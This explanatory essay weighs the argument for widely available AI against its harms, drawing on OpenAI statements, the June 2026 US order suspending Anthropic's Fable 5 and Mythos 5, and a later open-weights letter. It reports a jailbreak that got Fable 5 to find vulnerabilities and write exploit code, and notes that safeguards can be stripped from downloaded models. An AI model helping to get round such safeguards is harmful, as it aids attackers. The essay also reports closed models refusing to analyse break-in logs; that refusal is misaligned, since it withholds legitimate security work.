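# Should AI be widely available even if some harm follows? The democratisation argument

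## Kinds of access, kinds of harm, and what democratisation means

The democratisation argument in AI policy is that powerful AI should reach as many people as possible, even though some harm will follow, because the alternative is control by a few companies or governments. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument in a speech in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said a society that shares control has to accept that "some things are going to go wrong" in return for protection against a single failure that is "mega wrong", by which he meant "cemented totalitarian control". He called this exchange a fundamental trade-off of democracy.

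Safety advocates answer that some harms cannot be undone, and that developers should restrict or test the most capable systems first. It is hard to judge between the two positions while the main terms are vague. "Access" can mean a chatbot account or a copy of the model on one's own computer. "Harm" covers both a wrong answer and an epidemic, and "democratisation" has at least four meanings, some of which conflict.

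### The ladder of access

An AI model of the kind in dispute is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most disputes about access are about who holds that file and who may only send requests to the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, argued that developers have more choices than "open" and "closed", and laid out six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses a similar scale with seven levels, but four are enough here.

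| Step | Who can use the model | Who can monitor its use | Who can correct it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Vetted partners | Organisations on an approved list | The developer | The developer | The developer, or a government with power over it |
| Hosted access | Members of the public who accept the terms | The developer | The developer, for all users at once | The developer, or a government with power over it |
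| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Each operator, for its own copy | Each operator, for its own copy | Nobody |

The first two steps are restricted access. The last two are broad access, provided that the general public can actually get in.

When a system is used only internally, the developer has complete control and outsiders have almost no way to check how it is used. Solaiman notes that at the most closed end of the scale, people outside a small group may not know the system exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists, as work still to be done, secure infrastructure that would alert outside authorities when internal deployments cross regulatory thresholds.

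When a model is released only to vetted partners, someone has to choose them, and in two recent cases the US government helped decide who got access. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Hours later its rival Anthropic announced that the government would let it supply Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

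Hosted access means the model runs on machines the developer controls or rents, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider can identify users, limit how much they do and block any of them at any time. The provider can also fix the model for everyone at once, but the same control lets it change the model without notice. This control is imperfect. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by training it further on their own examples, which can override its safeguards even though the customer never holds the weights.

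Access to a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly and completely, and the developer does not always make that decision. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, which Anthropic had pitched as a safer version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that by 1 July the government had lifted the controls and access was back.

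Open weights are a model's trained parameters, released for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most of these releases leave out the training code and data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take copies down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. A motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

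At this point, control passes to whoever runs each copy. A clinic can keep its patients' records on its own machines instead of sending them to a company's servers, and a fraudster can train the refusals out of the model with nobody watching.

Open weights also do not guarantee broad access in practice. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that, at early 2025 prices, running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, would take at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each. That comes to $200,000 before the cost of servers, and running the model at its original numerical precision would cost $300,000. Renting machines is cheaper upfront, and small models run on a personal computer. For most people, though, a free hosted service is easier to use than a frontier model they have to download and run themselves.

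A developer can widen access to a model in stages. This staged release is easier to think of as movement between levels of access, though Solaiman counts it as a level of its own. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through an interface, and the developer released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

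Model weights sometimes become public without the developer's permission. Stability AI, a start-up, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta restricted the weights of its first LLaMA model to academics and others whom it approved case by case, but within about a week they were on a public file-sharing network. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. It is therefore uncertain how well vetting users or keeping weights on secure servers prevents leaks. After a leak, the developer has no more control over the weights than if it had released them openly.

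### Four meanings of democratisation

"Democratising AI" sounds like a single goal. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found companies using the phrase for four.

- **Use.** More people can use AI systems, because prices fall and the interfaces require no training.
- **Development.** More people can build and adapt systems. More than 1,000 volunteers worked on the language model BLOOM, for instance, which handles 46 languages.
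- **Profits.** The money that AI earns spreads beyond the firms that control it, through taxes, philanthropy or a binding promise by a firm to give away part of any enormous windfall.
- **Governance.** More people have influence over the decisions about how AI is used, built and shared, whether through legislation, public hearings or assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

The first three are about access to something, while governance is about how a society makes decisions. A society can democratically decide to restrict something. Seger gives the examples of speed limits and controls on medicines in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*

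Seger and colleagues use the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from running it, and adapting it to find new toxins takes little work. If a well-informed public decided that only licensed laboratories may run the tool, its governance would become more democratic but its use less so. The benefits might still spread widely, since the medicines can go to anyone who needs them.

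The conflict can run the other way. When Stability AI made Stable Diffusion free to download, its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said the company would rather trust the community than have "a centralised, unelected entity" control the technology. Seger finds this ironic because, although the release greatly widened use and development, one company had decided by itself that everyone should have a tool that can make both art and damaging fake pictures of real people.

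Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, because the other three kinds of democratisation are good only where they fit the wishes of the people affected. Somebody who thinks that people have a right to a tool whatever the majority prefers will not accept that ranking. Seger and colleagues also advise speakers who only mean "available to everyone" to say something like "broad accessibility", which is easier to accept.

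Altman's speech drew on more than one of the four. He said that tools and wealth were not enough and that people also need "agency and power". Together these cover use, profits and at least part of governance. But the trade he described was about sharing control. A ChatGPT account lets people use AI, and it takes a further argument to show that this gives them a share of control.

### Sorting the harms

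"Some things are going to go wrong" covers too much to be accepted or refused as a whole. Three distinctions break it up.

One way to distinguish harms is by intent. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause. An accident is harm that nobody intended, which a system causes through its errors or by acting against its operators' wishes. Open weights can make both worse. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result, so that people without that skill need only download it. On accidents, they describe a business that fine-tunes a model on harmless data and weakens its safety training by mistake, and a flaw in a popular base model that spreads to every product built on it.

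Some harms fit neither heading. Bengio and colleagues have a separate category for systemic risks, such as effects on employment and on people's autonomy, which can arise even when every system works as its maker intended. Tse and colleagues exclude both systemic risks and loss of control over AI systems from their framework because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes either worse than proprietary release does.

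Who bears the harm also matters. A person who is harmed by relying on a chatbot's bad advice at least had the chance to weigh that risk against the convenience. Victims of voice-cloning fraud or fake intimate images may never have used an AI system. Solaiman and colleagues note that minors have both made such images and suffered from them. The argument that users should be free to take risks therefore applies much better to bad advice than to fraud or fake images.

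The third distinction is between harm that people can recover from and harm that they cannot. Money lost to fraud can sometimes be repaid, and a company with offline backups can rebuild its systems after an attack, but deaths cannot be reversed. How serious the harms between these extremes are depends largely on resilience, a society's ability to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm caused with or by AI. The same attack might disrupt one hospital for an afternoon and destroy another's records. Tse and colleagues therefore hold that a model can be safe enough to release in one society but too dangerous in another, or too dangerous now but acceptable later.

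An irreversible release does not necessarily cause irreversible harm, though the two are easy to confuse. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that open release of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The exposure to misuse is permanent, but the harms that follow may be small and repairable, or there may be none. A developer can quickly switch off a hosted model, but it could still help somebody do permanent damage before then.

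Both sides of Altman's trade-off include irreversible harms. "Cemented" control is by definition hard to undo, and it would harm nearly everyone. On the access side, he warned in the same speech that openly available biological models could help people create new pathogens.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds its framework for assessing misuse around *marginal risk*, the harm a single release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Bengio and colleagues caution that small additions can still build up to a large total over many releases, even if each one looked acceptable when it was made.

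A *substitute* is another model or tool that gives a user much the same capability as the one withheld. Anthropic pointed to substitutes in its response to the June order. It said other public models could find the same minor software flaws that a tester had found by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

Agreeing to Altman's trade in general leaves open which harms a society should accept, at which step of access and for which benefit, and who gets to decide. A person can accept that millions of users will sometimes get bad advice from a hosted chatbot, in return for cheap help with medicine or schoolwork, and still oppose the free download of a model that would help a stranger make a pathogen. Another might accept the download because it reduces the power of a few companies, but object to a company making that decision alone.

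## OpenAI's case for accepting some harm

OpenAI has defended wide release since at least 2023, but its main reason has changed. At first the company argued that people needed practice with weak systems before strong ones arrived. By 2026 Altman was arguing mostly about power. The company still gives both reasons, though they do not always support the same policy.

### Five statements, 2023 to 2026

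In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it wanted to deploy less powerful AI systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), so that the world would not have only "one shot to get it right". It defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". A gradual transition would give people and governments time to try the systems, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI added that it was hard to plan without real experience because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It mentioned decentralised power only in a list of benefits, alongside more research and new ideas. OpenAI also said it would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential, and would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms outweighed the benefits.

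Two years later, in his blog post *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman treated safety and individual empowerment as goods to trade against each other. He expected people to need more control over the technology than in the past, including through "open-sourcing more". He also expected some unpopular safety limits, but thought the general direction should be towards empowerment. The other likely path he saw was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance.

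In his New Delhi speech of February 2026, Altman listed democratisation first among his three core beliefs. He called it "the only fair and safe path forward", according to the transcript on Dailymotion, and said that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He said some people would accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", but he would not. Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns* reports that at a press briefing the same day, he said concentrating AI power would be "disastrously bad", "even if it was in the name of safety". He said OpenAI would start conservatively but would also let people do things with the technology "that we ourselves might not like". As evidence, he cited his own study of history, but Rediff's report quotes no examples.

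That April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, Altman wrote a personal post comparing the contest over AGI to a struggle for the "ring of power". He proposed sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. On 26 April, Altman (2026) made this company policy in *Our principles*. He wrote that either "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or people would hold power in a decentralised way. OpenAI is an obvious candidate to be one of those companies, and he wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone.

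Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in their June statement, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), that a future with widely distributed power is safer because more of the world can then help to build defences. They said one of OpenAI's three main goals was to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in arguing for wide access. That is a good reason to check its argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

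### The argument in four premises

None of these statements sets out the case as a formal argument. Put together, they come to roughly this:

1. Control of very capable AI will be either concentrated in a few hands or shared among many people.
2. Concentrated control risks a tyranny so entrenched that nobody can undo it.
3. Things will also go wrong under shared control, but society can recover from each failure.
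4. Society learns to cope with AI only by using each successive system.

Therefore society should share AI widely and accept some harm.

Altman has stated the first two premises almost in those words. In New Delhi he said that the visions AI companies offer reduce to "either unilateral control or decentralized power". He has not stated the premise about recovery, but his trade-off depends on it. If the "things" that go wrong under sharing were as permanent as "cemented totalitarian control", there would be much less reason to prefer them. He stated the premise about learning in 2023 and repeated it in New Delhi.

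The claim about learning is a reason to release AI systems without waiting, because a society that gets a powerful system without having used weaker ones will probably handle it badly. This is separate from the question of who should control AI. One company could release every new system to billions of users, let them learn from it, and still keep sole control of the weights and the ability to shut the system down.

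### GPT-2 and the origin of iterative deployment

Altman traces OpenAI's belief in learning through release to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that the company announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size, calling the decision an experiment and acknowledging that it might be wrong. The company knew that other researchers could build their own copy, but withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and leave time to discuss what such systems might do.

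Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

In May OpenAI released a larger version and called the procedure staged release. It paused between versions to study the effects of each. By August, when it released a third version, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also had results from research partners, including a survey by researchers at Cornell University that tested news articles written by GPT-2. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. In one group of readers, 72% judged these articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious.

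OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to release the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, although in August the company had written that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Still, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

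OpenAI has since drawn two different lessons from these nine months. Its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the caution to a view of AGI that the company has given up. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump to world-changing systems, and on that view it made sense to practise by treating weak models with more caution than they deserved. It now expects a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI releases successive systems to the public for this purpose, a practice it calls iterative deployment.

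Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this history. According to Nolan, he said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps had foreshadowed iterative deployment. Altman came closer to that view in April 2026, when he wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

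His only reason for saying "misplaced" is hindsight, which does not prove much. GPT-2 tended to drift into non sequiturs after a few paragraphs, which made it a poor tool for fraud or propaganda. We can learn little about a model capable of much damage from one that was too weak to cause it. The evidence on GPT-2 itself was also thin when OpenAI released the full model. The company had looked for misuse of the smaller versions, but admitted that it could not be aware of all threats.

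A precaution can also be reasonable even if the danger never appears. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was deliberately creating one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, fears that the company mainly remembers that it "looked silly" and hasn't worked out why the decision was a mistake. GPT-2 shows that well-informed people inside a lab can overestimate how dangerous a model is, and presumably they could also underestimate the next one.

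Part of GPT-2's history counts against the claim that society learns *only* by using each system. Four research organisations studied the full model before its public release and learned a good deal about how persuasive its text was and how extremists could use it. They could not learn whether anyone would actually misuse it. OpenAI is right that some facts emerge only after release, and releasing a weak model is a low-risk way to find them.

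OpenAI's models may also improve too quickly for iterative deployment to work well. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best with frequent releases and small changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. The company's own figures support his doubt in at least one field, cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Three months gives a hospital or a water utility little time to learn from one model before the next arrives. Later steps may not be smaller, either. In September 2026 Altman told Axios that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

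The other problem is that releasing harmless models may bring dangerous ones closer. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander's reply to the 2023 statement, gives the pessimists' argument that "the fun chatbots burn timeline". If researchers would otherwise have twenty years to learn how to control superintelligence, they will have fewer if OpenAI's investment and research speed up the field. On this view, each release teaches society something but leaves less time to use the lesson. How much time is lost depends on how fast other companies would have moved without OpenAI.

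### Resilience, the second half of the argument

OpenAI does not claim that sharing AI is safe in itself. It proposes resilience as the response when sharing goes wrong. In New Delhi, Altman called resilience "a core safety strategy" but said it was not the only one, since developers still have to build safe systems.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the fullest account in *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the company's charitable foundation. He draws on the history of electricity. After Edison's first power station lit up part of Manhattan in 1882, bad wiring caused fires and killed workers and passers-by, and some cities debated giving electricity up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code then made electricity safer. Altman and Pachocki make the same point with cars and seatbelts.

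OpenAI's main biological example is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against an organism that does not exist yet, so Altman wants "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", defences that work whatever the organism is. Zaremba's examples are protective equipment, machines that clean indoor air, and better systems for spotting outbreaks early. He also wants to make it harder for malicious people to get the expertise, equipment and materials to create biological threats. A capable biology model provides expertise, so this goal is hard to reconcile with giving such models to everyone.

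An AI model that can find a flaw in a program can help a criminal exploit it or help the program's maintainers fix it first. Altman wants to use new models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and to train them to help everyone write safer code. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, describes "a limited window" for this work before AI-enabled attacks become far more common. It asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and to protect systems in other ways where a patch would interrupt an essential service.

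The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants when Zaremba wrote. He acknowledged that speed is the weak point of his comparison, since resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, while AI is changing within years. The order of events is also a problem, because in his own account of electricity, the protections came after the deaths. A society can learn that way from house fires, since nearly everyone survives each one and can improve the building code, but it is a much worse way to learn about engineered pandemics.

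Whether society can recover from each failure depends on which defences exist when it happens. OpenAI's own call for a surge of new defences implies that many do not exist yet.

### Are there only two options?

OpenAI's cybersecurity policy is hard to classify as either concentrated or shared control. Its action plan calls for "controlled acceleration", which means getting advanced capabilities quickly to trusted defenders, such as government agencies, infrastructure operators, banks and security companies, while keeping safeguards and monitoring in place. The plan's first pillar is "democratizing cyber defense", but the tools are for "trusted actors". Many organisations beyond OpenAI would get access, but the general public would not.

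Altman's post about the ring also offered individual empowerment and "making sure democratic system stays in control" as two ways to keep anyone from having it. The second is possible without the first, since a parliament could restrict a model and power over it would still not belong to a single company or a dictator. In New Delhi he suggested that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Under that system, many countries use nuclear power and nuclear medicine, but very few people can obtain enriched uranium.

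Altman could fairly reply that every option between wide access and concentrated control needs a gatekeeper, and that the gatekeeper gains power. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the Trump administration approved the customers. A government with that power could exclude its critics, and a temporary list could become permanent. This is a real drawback of restricted access, and it matters most where wide access would do little harm. But it shows only that the middle options may gradually concentrate power, not that they don't exist.

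Sharing AI may also fail to prevent tyranny. OpenAI's 2025 post listed censorship and surveillance as forms of misuse, and an authoritarian government can use a widely available model as easily as anyone else. Wide access makes it harder for a single developer to dominate everyone, but it does much less to restrain a state that already controls its police and networks. Altman said in New Delhi that "we don't yet know how to think about" a superintelligence aligned with dictators.

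### Pathogens and the premise about recovery

Altman's own example from New Delhi, an open biology model that helps someone create a pathogen, is the hardest test for the idea that society can recover from each failure. That would be a failure of shared control, and although society might recover from an engineered pandemic, the deaths would be irreversible.

Altman may not have meant to count pandemics among the "things" that will go wrong. "It's not in society's interest for ChatGPT to help people build bioweapons," he told Tucker Carlson, according to Fortune (2025). But ChatGPT is a hosted model, and refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public. To exclude pandemics from the harms society accepts, somebody would have to keep certain biological capabilities away from the general public, which is most of what safety advocates are asking for.

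Another reading is that Altman regards open biology models as inevitable. He said that they "will be" available, but he did not say that OpenAI would release them. On that reading, the example is a strong argument for air filters and early detection, which the world would need whatever OpenAI does. It is not a reason to make more such models available, or to do so sooner.

OpenAI's other texts do not support the premise either. The 2025 post sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI (systems that act against human intentions) and societal disruption. It says the risks of each kind range from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". The 2023 statement warned that a misaligned superintelligence, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, could do grievous harm to the world. So the company has recognised irreversible dangers on both sides. Choosing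 between them requires some idea of how likely each is under each policy, and none of the five statements gives an estimate.

The number of people with access also matters. Suppose a million people could use a model to start a pandemic, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of trying and succeeding. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%. Concentrated control reduces the number of people who could start a pandemic, but gives each of them far more power over everyone else.

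Altman's argument assumes that people can correct the harm AI causes and learn from it. That is true of many uses, such as when a chatbot writes a bad essay or gives wrong advice about a tax form. It could become true of some biological risks if defences such as air filters were good enough. The argument is therefore convincing for much of what people do with ChatGPT, but it fails for a biology model released before those defences are in place.

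### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI allows for exceptions. Altman wrote in April 2026 that, to minimise harm, the company would be cautious where it was uncertain and loosen its limits as evidence came in. He could imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and he expected times when it would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going any further. In the 2025 post, OpenAI said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only technologies the model had developed, such as a new drug.

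These exceptions answer much of the objection about pathogens, since few safety advocates would complain if OpenAI held back a dangerous biology model until defences caught up. But they also make the conclusion much weaker than the speech in New Delhi suggested. It becomes roughly "share by default, and restrict whatever could cause irreversible harm", which many safety advocates could accept. They would still disagree with OpenAI about where the restrictions should begin and how much evidence is needed to impose or lift them.

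OpenAI's texts differ on whether caution or release needs evidence to justify it. Nolan reports that Brundage thought the 2025 post set up a burden of proof on which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act, and otherwise "just keep shipping". Brundage called that mentality very dangerous for advanced systems. The April 2026 principles instead start with constraints and loosen them as evidence comes in. Yet the same document presents the worry about GPT-2 as misplaced, even though OpenAI handled that model just as the principles recommend, by being cautious while it was uncertain and relaxing as it learned more.

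None of the five statements specifies what evidence would be enough. OpenAI leaves that to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it wrote, and can revise, for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release.

The most ambitious part of the reply is Altman and Pachocki's proposal for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences can keep pace. No such organisation existed when they wrote, and they said that commercial and national competition is hard to escape. In the same plan, OpenAI's first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, and the company believes that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment research needs this help. But they also expect AI research by AI to determine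 the pace of progress within a few years, so OpenAI is working on something that could speed up development while the organisation that could slow it is still a proposal.

An organisation that could slow every leading developer would hold a great deal of power in the name of safety. That power is not the same as owning the technology, and many governments could share control of the organisation. Still, it is difficult to reconcile with Altman's remark in New Delhi unless some concentration of authority is acceptable when the alternative is irreversible harm.

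## The case for models anyone can download

OpenAI's argument for wide access is mostly about hosted models, which OpenAI can change or switch off. Advocates of open weights think hosted access gives the public too little. They argue that preventing a few companies or governments from controlling AI requires giving people copies that nobody can take back. The US government gave them their best example in June 2026.

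### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

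The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from the models came on the Friday evening and took effect immediately. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Customers who used the models through Amazon's cloud service also lost access. Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

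The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Researchers at Amazon had reported the method after using it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exploit test on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says they could all do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests are right, the order did very little to keep this capability from attackers.

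Outsiders could not judge the order, because the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as the order's most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department regularly sends such letters to firms that export chips to China, but it had never sent one this broad. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order stretched a law about transferring sensitive technology to cover merely using a model.

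The secrecy left people guessing about the motive. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by calling Mythos too dangerous for broad release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release."

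The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help test them.

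So a government could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, for reasons it did not publish, and return it in altered form. Many of those people live outside the United States and cannot vote there. Anyone who had built a business or a hospital system on Fable 5 would have had to switch to a weaker model or a competitor's. Bove writes that the company still faces the risk of another shutdown.

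It is a poor argument for publishing Fable 5 itself, though, because the classifiers are separate systems that someone running a downloaded copy could leave out. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share a model, so publishing Fable 5's weights would have come close to publishing Mythos 5. Central control makes hosted access insecure, but it also let Anthropic fix the bypass for every user. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models. It wanted a process set out in statute, "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that this order was none of those things.

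Open weights only partly protect access from government control. People can keep the copies they already have, but a government can still forbid a developer to publish its next model or punish companies for using existing ones.

### The July letter, and who gains from it

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the most capable models anywhere, with open weights. By late July, officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict such models, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. On 24 July Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face.

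Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 on 2 August. The later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, and three days after the letter it published its own position, which emphasised misuse and authoritarian governments.

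Many of the signatories would make money from the policy they recommend. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) sorts the original 25 into chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and every model developer among them already published weights. Nvidia would benefit because companies that run downloaded models on their own machines need chips and, unlike Google or Amazon, do not design their own.

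Anthropic has the opposite financial interest, because it sells access to models that only it holds. Axios observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. OpenAI and Google look like exceptions, since most of what they sell is closed, but they gave up little by signing because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. That matters a good deal to companies trying to catch up, but it doesn't directly affect whether the public can download a model. Because companies on both sides have money at stake, a long list of signatures is weak evidence, and the claims have to be judged on their merits.

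### Cost, competition and control

The signatories argue that open models save money because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on them without paying to train their own. These organisations can also use small, specialised models for everyday work and keep the expensive ones for "genuine frontier problems". This is plausible, but if most tasks don't need a frontier model, most of the savings come from having good, cheap open models and don't depend on anyone publishing a frontier model's weights.

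The argument about competition is that anyone can host an open model, so cloud companies, chipmakers and software firms compete to run it and build on it. Open models are already widely used and adapted. Huang said early in 2026 that they were generating one in four tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, reported that developers had shared 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

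Open models may not bring competition to *train* the best models. Brooks, who used to run public policy for Stability AI, accepts that if progress depends mainly on scale, only a few rich firms will be able to build frontier models, and those firms may share their models only for a time. Meta had by then delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep its most advanced systems closed. A start-up built on Llama can keep its copy forever, but it depends on Meta to release a better version.

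The letter is most convincing on control. The signatories want organisations to be able to keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. Brooks calls a hosted provider's assurances about privacy and access "parchment guarantees", whereas somebody who runs their own copy has a technical guarantee. They can also set their own rules on data retention and use. Customers of Fable 5, by contrast, had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a change that Anthropic admits carried "real costs". That July, Hugging Face turned to open models after closed ones refused to analyse the logs of a break-in.

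### Can many eyes read a model?

The signatories cite the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Publishing code let thousands of programmers find its flaws, and the signatories expect publishing model weights to do the same.

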